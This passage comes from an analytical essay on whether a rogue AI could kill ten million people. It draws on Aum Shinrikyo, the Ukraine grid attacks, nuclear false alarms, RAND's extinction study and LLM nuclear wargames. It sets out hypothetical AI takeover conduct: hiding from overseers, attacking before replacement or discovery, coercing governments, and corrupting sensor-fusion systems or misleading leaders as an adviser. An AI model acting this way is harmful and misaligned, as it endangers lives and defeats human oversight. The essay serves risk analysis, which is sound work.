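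*A high-level model of AI bargaining* raises the possibility that advanced AIs could bargain with each other using credible commitments that humans can't make. An AI might, for example, commit to retaliating. But this would influence a government only if the government could check the commitment, which would be hard with a system whose workings nobody understands.

An even bigger difficulty is that people can't check whether the AI is keeping its promises. People can meet a demand such as "Leave my servers alone," and the AI will notice if they don't, but it can't prove that it has deleted every copy of a weapon's design or stopped work on another. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes the inability to make credible threats or promises as a separate cause of failed cooperation that can remain even when both sides have all the relevant information.

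The problem gets worse if the AI is growing stronger, because it could later demand more. In Goldstein's analysis, this gives the side losing power a reason to attack early. An off switch isn't an easy compromise either, since accepting one makes the AI less powerful. Similarly, in Mohseni's model, humans who can still halt the AI will do so if they expect the later deal to be worse than the present one.

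This counts against the demand Shulman imagines, in which an AI tells governments not to interfere while it builds robots and factories that can survive without humanity. A government that agreed would give up its best means of resisting the next demand. A limited AI that wanted only to keep a few servers running would ask for much less, and governments might be more willing to agree.

### Bargaining with some humans against others

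The AI doesn't need everyone to agree. Shulman suggests that it could approach countries that lag behind in AI and offer them technology in exchange for workers and a place to build. Some of the benefits could be immediate and easy to verify, and each country would know that if it refused, another might accept. Patel doubts that even China or Russia would be foolish enough to make such a deal, but he thinks an AI might get its servers by posing as a human criminal group.

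Shulman's historical parallel is the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire. A small Spanish force with better weapons won battles and attracted local allies, who made up the overwhelming majority of the force that overthrew the empire. The Spanish later subjugated the allies too. But those allies could see the Spanish winning, whereas a limited rogue AI would have to attract allies without an army. It would also have much less to offer than the AIs in Shulman's scenario, whose knowledge he thinks might be worth as much as the planet.

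A rogue AI could offer stolen money, skilled hacking, or safety from its own weapon. An isolated government or a criminal gang might accept, especially if they thought they were dealing with people. Shulman himself warns against treating propaganda as a magic weapon, because people resist persuasion.

Mohseni's model helps explain why a few willing hosts could matter. If an AI can buy what it needs from any of several similar groups, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have had without a deal, no matter how much the AI depends on what they sell. Even if humans control all the electricity and chips, they can use that control against a rogue AI only if its potential suppliers act together. One country that agrees to supply it could be enough to keep it running.

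### The objection that the AI would destroy its own support

An AI needs electricity, working chips and people to repair the machines. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed the people who run the grid and make chips would destroy the system it runs on. Much of the necessary knowledge isn't written down. Engineers pass it on through apprenticeship, and other organisations have struggled to copy it. An AI might work it out for itself, but it couldn't be confident it had succeeded until it had shown in tests that it could run the whole supply chain.

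Building a replacement industry first is also risky. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that people would see ordinary robot factories and attack them before they were finished. While building them, the AI would depend on a few data centres that are vulnerable to airstrikes and power cuts.

Mohseni's model quantifies this dependence. Let x̄ be the share of resources that humans need to keep working, and let θ be the fraction of its productivity that the AI would keep without them. If the AI leaves humans their share, it gets 1 − x̄ of its maximum output. If it takes everything, it gets θ. If x̄ is 0.3 and θ is 0.1, the AI gets 0.7 by keeping humans at work and 0.1 by taking everything, so it has a strong reason to keep them even if it doesn't care about them at all. That reason disappears once θ rises above 0.7.

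Ajeya Cotra's *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) describes a milestone at which an AI population could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans, and considers it plausible within 5 to 10 years. Timothy B. Lee, in a discussion with Cotra titled *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, says it might never happen. Shulman thinks a compact "seed" of industry could let AIs rebuild after a war that destroyed everything else, but calls this a very extreme technological demand. Even on Cotra's view, an AI that went rogue today would depend on humans.

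The objection is therefore strong, but it has three gaps. First, some goals don't require the AI to survive. An AI whose only goal was to destroy a particular country, for example, might accept its own destruction. Shulman's point about individual copies doesn't go this far, because his AIs still want some copies to survive, along with the means to rebuild. But as Goldstein notes, more power and resources help with almost any goal, so an AI that is indifferent to its own survival is probably the exception.

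AI Impacts makes a good argument that a careful AI would not kill everyone before testing the replacement, because the gamble would be unacceptable. But an AI that was brilliant at biology and poor at judging how industry works might wrongly think it was ready.

The third gap matters most for narrow leverage, because a catastrophe need not destroy what the AI depends on. Ten million people are about one in 800 of the world's population. COVID-19 killed more than that, and power stations and chip factories kept running. Dependence gives an AI good reason to avoid causing human extinction but much less reason to avoid an attack that kills ten million people, which might disrupt the search for it or prove that its threats are real. However, the AI would have to be confident that the damage would stop there, and a contagious disease is hard to contain once it has spread.

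An AI that wants to keep its servers has a reason to bargain, but it depends on a functioning society to run them. Governments might not believe its threat to wreck society, since carrying it out would hurt the AI too. The threat would be easier to believe from an AI that doesn't care about surviving, but that AI would have less reason to bargain. A threat to kill a limited number of people partly avoids this problem, because the AI could carry it out and still have a functioning society to depend on.

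*How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, a story by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, describes an AI that solves the dependence problem before it attacks. Clymer says the story is not a prediction. The AI, called U3, thinks far faster than human experts and secretly controls its developer's data centres. It has little physical power, so it uses a biological attack as an "equalizer" to reduce humanity to its level. By then it has built hidden industrial bases on every major continent and chosen human allies to protect from the disease. It offers vaccines and resistant crops to governments that surrender. Russia accepts, while China and the United States ignore the offer.

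Even in this story, the disease doesn't guarantee victory. U3 wins because it can rebuild faster than its enemies and first tricks China and the United States into a war that uses up their missiles. An AI with the same weapon but no bases might kill as many people and then lose its electricity. Clymer admits that he hasn't studied biology seriously since high school, so we can't judge from the story how hard such a weapon would be to make.

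### Attacking early or waiting

U3 attacks when it does because rival AIs are becoming more numerous and capable. The same pressure drives Sotala's "wars of the desperate AIs", in which an AI's slim chance of success would shrink if it waited. Such an AI might only want enough independence to defend itself against stronger AIs, rather than control of the world. Shulman adds that an AI may expect its developer to replace it with a newer model, or fear that someone will discover its plans.

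Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of success today, and preparation adds one percentage point a month. Each month, a rival might act first, or people might find or replace the AI, and any of these would end its chances. If the combined risk is 2% a month, the AI does best to wait about 44 months, which gives it an overall chance of 20%. If the risk is 10%, it does best to attack after about four months, with an overall chance of 6%. If the risk is above roughly 17%, it does best to attack at once, with a 5% chance.

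Better detection would therefore make this AI attack sooner, but it would cut its overall chance of success from 20% to 5%. The example also assumes that an AI gets nothing if it never attacks. An AI that only wanted to keep running might do better to stay hidden and earn money, and one that expected its successor to share its goals would lose little by being replaced.

Early attacks could be good news if they fail, since they would warn people while the AIs were still weak. With many rogue AIs, there is reason to expect such failures, because the first to attack will tend to be the one that most overestimates its own readiness.

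For example, suppose a successful takeover needs 12 months of preparation, and each AI independently guesses a figure between 6 and 18 months, with every figure equally likely. A single AI is as likely to attack too early as too late. With three AIs, the first attack comes at month 9 on average and has a seven in eight chance of being premature. With eleven, it comes at month 7 on average and is almost certain to be premature. Copies of one model would offer less protection, since their guesses would not be independent.

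But an AI that attacks too early to take over may still be able to cause a catastrophe. If killing ten million people took 6 months of preparation, all of these AIs would be ready to do it by the time they attacked. If it took 10 months, the first of the eleven would probably fail at that too, and people would get a real warning. The hopeful view therefore depends on mass killing being almost as hard to prepare as a takeover.

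People would also have to recognise the warning, and the players in the RAND exercise couldn't tell whether they were facing a rogue AI or China. If people did recognise it and began a worldwide search, the monthly risk of being found would rise for every AI still in hiding. Some of those AIs might then do best to attack immediately with whatever they had ready.

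## The historical record of small groups, infrastructure failures and nuclear false alarms

A group that attacks with whatever weapon it has ready may find that it doesn't work. This happened several times to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that ran the most extensive biological weapons programme ever discovered outside a government. Its history is the closest thing we have to a test of whether a small, determined group can kill huge numbers of people with biological weapons.

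### A cult with money and scientists

Aum began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Bleek reports in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that it was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, and that it bought rifles and a military helicopter from the former Soviet Union. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, at first taught that his followers would survive a coming apocalypse. After the cult spent heavily on the 1990 parliamentary elections and won almost no votes, he seems to have decided that it should cause the apocalypse.

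The head of the biological programme had studied agricultural and veterinary medicine and then virology, and another senior member was a doctor. About a dozen people in Asahara's inner circle carried out the attacks. Ordinary members helped staff the weapons facilities, probably often without knowing what they were making. An AI that recruited people might divide the work in the same way, though it would lack a cult's devoted followers.

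In 1990, Aum sprayed large quantities of what it hoped was a deadly toxin near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the Japanese parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, and the police didn't notice. The cult tried again in 1993 with a different agent. Police took samples after neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody tested them until after the cult's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway. Several members accidentally breathed in what they had made and reported no ill effects.

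Bleek thinks Aum most likely never obtained a harmful agent. If it had, the cult would still have struggled to produce the agent, avoid harming its own members, and spread the agent in a form that affected many people. Improving at only one of these steps would probably have gained it little.

Much of the difficulty lay in practical skills that people learn in a laboratory rather than by reading. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, interviewed imprisoned cult members for the main study of the programme, Danzig, Sageman and Leighton's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he said that growing bacteria takes a hands-on feel, whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. The head of Aum's biological programme lacked hands-on experience with bacteria.

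Secrecy made Aum's work harder. The group avoided legitimate suppliers, presumably because it feared that investigators could trace a purchase. A rogue AI would often face the same choice between getting what it needed and staying hidden.

However, Aum was badly run. Its members looked into earthquake machines and giant mirrors in space, lost interest in projects quickly, and moved to mass production without checking that they had anything dangerous. Bleek finds this both reassuring and worrying, since a more competent group might not repeat these mistakes. He worked on the early stages of Danzig's study, so his account is not an independent check on it.

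Aum was more successful with chemical weapons. On 20 March 1995, it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway. Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* reports that thirteen people eventually died and more than 5,500 were injured. Killing ten million people would take about 770,000 attacks as deadly as this one. Biology could give a small group much more power because a contagious disease can spread from the people it first infects to others, while a chemical weapon harms only the people it reaches.

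Aum also shows how an attacker can get repeated attempts. Hardly anyone noticed its biological attacks, so the chance that a failure would end its efforts for good (q in the earlier formula) seems to have been low. The longest interruption began in 1990, when police arrested three leaders for an unrelated fraud over a land purchase. The cult feared a raid, dismantled its weapons facilities and didn't resume biological work until 1992. Its biological weapons never worked despite repeated attempts, but surviving those failures gave Aum time to switch to a weapon it could make.

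### What a government could build

The Soviet Union succeeded where Aum failed. It joined the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who emigrated to the United States in 1992, said that more than 60,000 people worked on it at its peak in the late 1980s. That is about six times Aum's membership in Japan. In 1979, an accidental leak from a military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people.

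A single attack would take fewer people than this workforce, because the Soviet programme developed many weapons at once and prepared to produce them in quantities suited to a world war. The minimum effort needed for a contagious weapon that kills millions probably lies between Aum's and the Soviet Union's. That range is very wide, and the historical record doesn't narrow it much or show whether AI help with laboratory work has lowered the minimum.

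### Two attacks on a power grid

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. The US government attributes the attack to the Russian state, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The companies sent staff to the substations to switch the power back on by hand. All customers had electricity again within three to six hours, according to SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation.

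The attackers had prepared for much longer than that. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (Lee, Assante and Conway, 2016) estimates that they had access to the companies' networks for more than six months, and describes the attackers as highly structured and well resourced. It rates the effect on the power system as low, because the attack reached a very small share of Ukraine's electricity users and didn't last long. The control systems took longer to recover than the power supply. CyOTE (2025), a project of Idaho National Laboratory, notes that staff were still operating the substations by hand more than two months after the attack.

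A year after the first attack, another power cut hit part of Kyiv and the surrounding area. It cut about one-fifth of the city's power consumption at that time of night, according to the BBC's *Ukraine power cut 'was cyber-attack'*. According to a University of Plymouth blog, it affected between 100,000 and 200,000 people. Engineers switched to manual operation, began restoring power within 30 minutes and finished in about an hour and a quarter, according to IBTimes UK's *Ukraine investigates possible cyberattack on power grid in Kiev*.

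Marina Krotofil, a security researcher who helped to investigate the second attack, told Reuters that the attackers had probably hidden in the network for six months, and that their team included quite a few people and an engineer who understood power systems (Polityuk, Vukmanovic and Jewkes, 2017, *Ukraine's power outage was a cyber attack*). Despite all this work, the attack cut power for just over an hour.

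The attackers achieved little for their effort, but they may not have been trying to do as much harm as possible. Krotofil thought they had not intended a large attack, although she also said that they failed to achieve all their goals. A government that attacks its neighbour's grid may hold back for fear of retaliation. The short outages are therefore weaker evidence about an attacker without that fear.

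Manual operation may also be harder elsewhere. In a *Wired* article that Low (2016) reposted, experts warned that a similar attack could have worse results in the United States, where many grid control systems had no manual backup. Even with a backup, someone has to go to each site to use it. Three companies could send crews to their own substations in one evening, but restoring a whole country's grid would take far more crews, who might have to work without reliable telephones or fuel.

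### A faulty update

On 19 July 2024, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. Doan and Day (2024), in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*, point out that this was under 1% of Windows devices. The outage still disrupted airlines, businesses and healthcare, because many of the affected machines belonged to large organisations.

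The CrowdStrike outage is estimated to have cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion, according to CBS News' *CrowdStrike says more than 97% of Windows sensors are back online*. One mistake at one company therefore did enough economic damage to reach the Bounded category on Stix and colleagues' scale, though the loss from ten million deaths would be well over 100 times larger.

By 25 July, more than 97% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were working again, and the worst-hit airline, Delta, was back to normal, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike CEO Kurtz*. (A sensor is the company's program on a customer's machine. The percentage may include sensors that never failed, so it doesn't show exactly how many of the crashed computers were working.)

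This recovery took about six days even though CrowdStrike withdrew the update and told its customers how to repair their machines. An attacker would not help with repairs and could strike again while they were under way. But CrowdStrike already had its customers' permission to change software on millions of computers. An attacker would first have to gain similar access without anyone noticing.

### False warnings of nuclear attack

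Engineers in Ukraine had hours to respond, and CrowdStrike's customers had days. Officers who see a warning of nuclear attack may have only minutes.

False signs of an attack were common in the American warning system. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes three levels of emergency conference for assessing them. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine conferences at the lowest level and another 147 about detections that might have been a threat to North America. Only four cases went to the middle level, and one of those was a real Soviet training launch. None reached the highest level, which would have brought in the president.

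One of the four came on 3 October 1979, when a radar detected the remains of a rocket falling out of orbit and the system reported a missile. William Odom, a military assistant at the White House, got a phone call about it at four in the morning. He found the call "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes he had left, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

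A more serious alarm followed on 9 November. Software that simulated a Soviet attack somehow reached the live display at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that warns of missile attacks. The display showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines. Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979) includes the explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown sent to President Carter. Officers at other command posts noticed inconsistencies within a minute, because they also received data directly from satellites and radars, which were working normally and showed no attack. They took less than six minutes to establish that the warning was false. Ten fighters still took off, and so did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board.

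Accounts differ on how dangerous this was. Brown, who found the episode reassuring overall, told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any US nuclear forces. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. The best-known story comes from Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary. He says the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, heard that 2,200 missiles were coming and was a minute from calling Carter when he learned that the alarm was false. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates this to November 1979, but Kimball dates it to June 1980. Brown's account is the closest to the events, but he had a reason to defend the system. The NORAD commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that months of tests had failed to reproduce the exact fault.

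On 3 June 1980, a display at the US bomber command showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later, it showed more. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. A faulty chip in a NORAD communications computer had replaced some of the zeros with 2s in messages giving the number of missiles launched. Officers doubted the warning because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts received different figures. Three days later, NORAD reproduced the fault while looking for its cause, and the crews started their engines again.

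Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had been in no way close to nuclear war. But they also worried that officers might have been slow to recognise a real attack if one had followed, since there had been some confusion even after the officers decided that the data were false.

Stanislav Petrov had less information to check when a Soviet warning system gave a false alarm on 26 September 1983. He was on duty at a bunker outside Moscow when satellites reported five American missiles. Tensions were high because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people. Petrov's orders were to pass such a warning up the chain of command, according to RFE/RL. He judged that the alarm was false because he thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, and because he distrusted the satellite system. Ground radar could only have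 confirmed an attack some minutes later, and it showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today. If he had passed the warning on, his superiors would still have had to decide whether to launch, so we can't be sure that he prevented a war.

The absence of a launch is weak evidence that the risk was low. If the alarms of November 1979, June 1980 and September 1983 had each had a 20% chance of ending in a nuclear launch, the chance that none of them did would still have been about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The record is also subject to a selection effect, because if one of these alarms had started a nuclear war, there might be few people left to study it.

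According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan thinks American officers might have acted more quickly if the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 had come during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. In 1985, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that NORAD had addressed the known problems but that false events still occurred. These cases are more than forty years old, and nuclear safeguards may be better or worse now.

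### How far these cases apply to a rogue AI

These cases suggest that mass killing requires skilled people, and that manual controls and human judgement can stop most other threats. However, those protections depended on conditions that a rogue AI might change. Aum lacked people with the right laboratory skills, but an AI with money might hire some. The Ukrainian companies could restore power by hand partly because the attackers had left most of the equipment usable.

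Human judgement worked in the American alarms because officers could compare the false data with accurate data from separate sensors. The errors were also easy to doubt, since a broken chip doesn't make its false numbers agree with one another. Someone trying to deceive the officers would try to make the warning plausible, but they would have to deceive several separate systems at once, which is much harder than causing a false alarm in one.

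No attacker in these cases was both willing and able to kill millions. Aum was willing but unable, and the Soviet programme may well have been able, but its leaders never ordered such an attack. This is Sotala's point about the values of people in key positions, and it means that the low death tolls are weak evidence about an attacker with both the will and the ability, which a rogue AI might be. However, an AI that tried to build an organisation on the Soviet scale would have to rely on many people, who could refuse to help or report it to the police.

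A human group can't copy itself. Aum's weapons work ended after police arrested Asahara and other key members, whereas an uncontainable AI could lose many of its copies and carry on with the rest. But copies wouldn't solve Aum's main problem, because more software doesn't add people to do the laboratory work.

There are also very few cases. Bleek counts only two known attempts outside governments to make biological weapons and spread them through the air. One was Aum's, and the other was a series of contaminated letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. Even if one in four such attempts would kill millions, there would be a 56% chance that neither of the first two did (0.75 × 0.75). The count may also miss some attempts, since Aum's own attacks in 1990 went unnoticed at the time.

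## Scenario studies and simulated nuclear crises

No AI has attempted a mass killing, and few small groups have. Researchers therefore also work through imagined cases, checking each step against what is known about weapons, diseases and the climate. RAND published one such study in May 2025, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

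Vermeer describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* how a team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They expected the hypothesis to hold because humans are adaptable, numerous and spread across the planet. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They then looked at how an AI might exploit nuclear war, disease and climate change.

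They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter (the cooling that follows when smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight) would probably leave survivors. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

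The team was less sure about disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. Vermeer's team thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to find and kill the communities that isolated themselves. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the study at length, reports that the team could not tell whether this was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out.

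The climate scenario gave the most alarming result. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's yearly output of plastic, could leave nowhere on Earth fit for humans. Faster warming from carbon dioxide would not, because people could move towards the poles. The study calls warming from the industrial gases "a true extinction threat" and a potential falsification of its hypothesis, though it adds that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it.

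The study supports the hypothesis less than its sceptical reputation suggests. The nuclear scenario did not refute the hypothesis, the disease scenario was inconclusive, and the climate scenario may have refuted it. The team also considered combinations of scenarios. For example, a disease would not have to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear strikes hit the places where survivors gathered.

According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to succeed in any of these scenarios:

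- the objective of causing human extinction;
- control over key physical systems, such as the means to launch weapons or manufacture chemicals;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep running without humans to maintain it.

He thinks an attempt would fail if any of the four were missing, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident.

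Failing to find a scenario in a search like this doesn't prove that none exists. Three people examined three threats, and a far more intelligent AI might find a method that none of them thought of. This matters less for a limited rogue AI, which is more likely to depend on weapons people already know about.

### What the findings imply for ten million deaths

Extinction would mean about 800 times the ten million deaths that count as a catastrophe here. Several of the obstacles to extinction that reassured RAND have little bearing on a catastrophe of that smaller size.

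The difference is greatest for nuclear weapons. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, note that the atomic bombs killed at least 140,000 people in Hiroshima and 74,000 in Nagasaki, and that one weapon today could kill hundreds of thousands. At 200,000 deaths each, 50 weapons, or about 0.4% of the world's warheads, would kill ten million people.

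Death estimates for actual war plans were much higher. American planners estimated in 1955 that their attack would kill 60 million people in the Soviet Union. The estimate for the 1962 plan was 285 million in the targeted countries, and Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear planning, later recalled projections of up to 600 million worldwide. None of these figures includes deaths from famine. Some climate scientists think that 100 bombs on cities could put up to two billion people at risk of starvation, although Maas and colleagues note that others dispute the models.

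For disease, the lower threshold removes the obstacle RAND considered most important. An epidemic that infected a quarter of the world and killed one in 200 of those infected would cause ten million deaths, even if isolated communities escaped. The lower threshold doesn't make the early steps easier in the same way. Someone still has to make a working pathogen, and RAND thought an AI would need human help or generally capable robots to do that.

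The lower threshold of ten million deaths helps a limited AI least in the climate scenario. RAND did not calculate how much gas would kill that many people, but even 1% of the amount needed for extinction would be several million tonnes. To produce that much, the AI would have to run a large chemical industry for years without anyone questioning its purpose. The gradual warming would also give people time to find the source and stop it.

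RAND's list of necessary abilities looks quite different at the lower bar:

| Needed for extinction, according to RAND | Needed to kill ten million people? |
|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | No. A nuclear war could kill that many by mistake, or as a side effect of another aim |
| Control over key physical systems | Only in part. The AI might get states or hired people to use systems they already control |
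| The ability to persuade people and avoid detection | Yes, though not through the collapse of society |
| The ability to run without human maintainers | No. People could go on dying after the AI had lost its power supply |

This doesn't make a catastrophe likely, since the remaining abilities are hard to get. But RAND studied a different question, so its findings aren't evidence that a rogue AI couldn't kill millions.

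### The reply that loss of control comes first

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on extinction risks, published a reply called *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It argues that those who seize power seldom do it by killing everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the country's nine million inhabitants. According to the reply, an AI that had taken control in a similar way could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

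A commenter on the reply objected that this changes the question, because RAND had deliberately limited its study to ways of killing everyone, and losing control doesn't make nuclear weapons any better at that. The answer was that control does make extinction easier, because a ruler can take its time and can order some people to kill others or to build weapons under a false pretext.

The commenter is right that the Observatory answers a different question. But an estimate of how likely extinction is in any form has to include the slow route. RAND's hypothesis was about whether AI is an extinction threat at all, so leaving out the slow route is a real gap.

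The Dutch example is less convincing for an AI with narrow leverage. Germany had already invaded by land, its bombers could have destroyed another city the next day, and its army was there to govern the country afterwards. A few escaped AIs might be able to cause one disaster, but they would have no army to make use of a surrender.

If the Rotterdam ratio held for the whole world, about a million deaths would be enough to make humanity give in. That is a tenth of the death toll that counts as a catastrophe here, so in the Observatory's view an AI might disempower people without causing a catastrophe.

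The reply also points to a part of the RAND study that matters more for the lower bar. RAND considered three ways AI could lead to the use of nuclear weapons and judged two of them to be serious risks: deceiving people with authority over the weapons, and gaining unauthorised control of nuclear systems. According to the Observatory, RAND's only reason for not counting these as existential was that it thought a single nuclear winter was unlikely to cause extinction.

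### How an AI could affect a nuclear decision

A rogue AI would have no nuclear weapons, so it would have to make states use theirs. Maas and colleagues, who draw on a typology by James Johnson, call it *catalytic escalation* when a third party sets off a nuclear war between two others by interfering with their command systems. They distinguish this from intentional escalation, in which a state escalates because it expects to gain, and from two kinds of mistake. In inadvertent escalation, leaders act on wrong information. In accidental escalation, human and technical failures combine to cause a nuclear attack that nobody properly decided on.

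These categories can overlap. A rogue AI that fed false information to a government would be a catalyst, and the government's response would look like inadvertent escalation to everyone else. Maas and colleagues outline six scenarios for AI in, around or against nuclear weapons systems. These include AI being given a part in launch decisions, AI speeding up a crisis until leaders have too little time to think, and AI being used in systems peripheral to nuclear command.

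Gaining direct access to launch systems is probably the hardest route to nuclear catastrophe for an AI. Governments keep these systems apart from public networks, require codes that few people hold, and have more than one person carry out a launch. An AI would have to get past all of these protections, which differ from country to country. RAND expects that an AI would try to do so through computer systems rather than physically, at some future time when safeguards are weak.

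A government could make it much easier for rogue AIs to cause a nuclear catastrophe by giving an AI the authority to launch. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether a state was keeping its word.

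The Soviet Union built a system, known as Perimeter or "Dead Hand", to launch its nuclear arsenal more or less automatically, though it still had a few human operators. Once switched on in a crisis, it would launch if its sensors detected a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin. Some American commentators have called for an AI-supported version, but Maas and colleagues found that few governments seemed interested in automating launch decisions.

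A promise to keep a human in charge of nuclear decisions does not guarantee that the human sees accurate warning data. RAND describes "hard" disinformation, meaning manipulated technical data or signals that deceive decision-makers. The main safeguard is to have several independent sensors, which American officers used to recognise the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

The value of this safeguard depends on what officers already believe. Suppose that in peacetime they think there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that an attack is under way, and that a certain warning is 100 times more likely during a real attack than at other times. After the warning, they should put the chance at about 1%. In a severe crisis they might start from 5%, and the same warning would raise this to 84%. If a second, independent sensor then shows nothing, and that result is 100 times less likely during a real attack than at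 other times, the chance falls back to 5%.

An AI that could deceive only one sensor would therefore probably fail, even in a crisis. But if a military combines the data from all its sensors in one computer system before officers see it, corrupting that system could make every sensor appear to agree. People may also trust a machine's judgement over their own, a tendency Maas and colleagues call automation bias. They warn that adding a safety system can sometimes raise the overall risk, either because of this bias or because it makes the whole system harder to understand.

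**Influence on leaders.** The last route is to mislead the people who decide whether to launch. RAND's "soft" disinformation consists of messages about an adversary that lead decision-makers to believe a strike is necessary. In the United States, the president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's approval, so misleading one person might be enough. The safeguards here are less technical. Leaders have other advisers, intelligence agencies can check a claim against their own sources, and governments can use a hotline to ask each other what is happening. All of these take time, and leaders have little of it in a nuclear crisis.

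Rogue AIs could also take this route if a government uses AI for advice. An AI that already summarises intelligence or drafts options wouldn't have to break into any systems. If it had gone rogue, it could leave out a reassuring fact or make one option look better than it is. A commitment to human control wouldn't prevent this, because a human would still make the decision.

### Language models as leaders in a crisis

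Researchers have tested how current AI systems act in simulated nuclear crises, although these systems had not gone rogue. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had three language models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, are AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

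On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and saw them as verbal descriptions rather than numbers on a scale. Each turn also carried a small chance that an accident would replace a side's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that side would know it was an accident.

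The models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic attack, meaning one on the enemy's homeland. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because accidents raised its already extreme choices to the maximum.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
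|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Went at least as far as a strategic threat | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% (both by accident) |
| Won, in games without a deadline | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Won, in games with a deadline | 33% | 38% | 75% |

Eight of the options involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to surrender. No model chose any of them, even when it was losing. Threats didn't work well, and the opponent backed down only 25% of the time after an action at the nuclear level.

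The GPT-5.2 results matter most for anyone testing an AI adviser, because a test with no deadline would have given a very misleading idea of how the model behaves under pressure. It was so restrained without a deadline that it lost every game against the other models, but it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with one. In one game it spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint, then launched a large nuclear attack on the next turn. Payne suspects that its safety training had set a high threshold for aggression rather than a ban, but he can't prove this without access to the training.

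There are good reasons not to read these numbers as predictions. The states were fictional, the game had a winner, and the instructions sometimes encouraged aggression. In one scenario, the rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne couldn't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the story. No humans played the same games, and people who knew that no one would die might also use nuclear weapons freely.

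*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) adds that all of Payne's games were in English. This may matter, since Jensen and colleagues cite research in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* also describes one of the few comparisons with humans, a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models' responses to a simulated crisis between the United States and China could be more aggressive than those of national security experts.

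### A larger test with single questions

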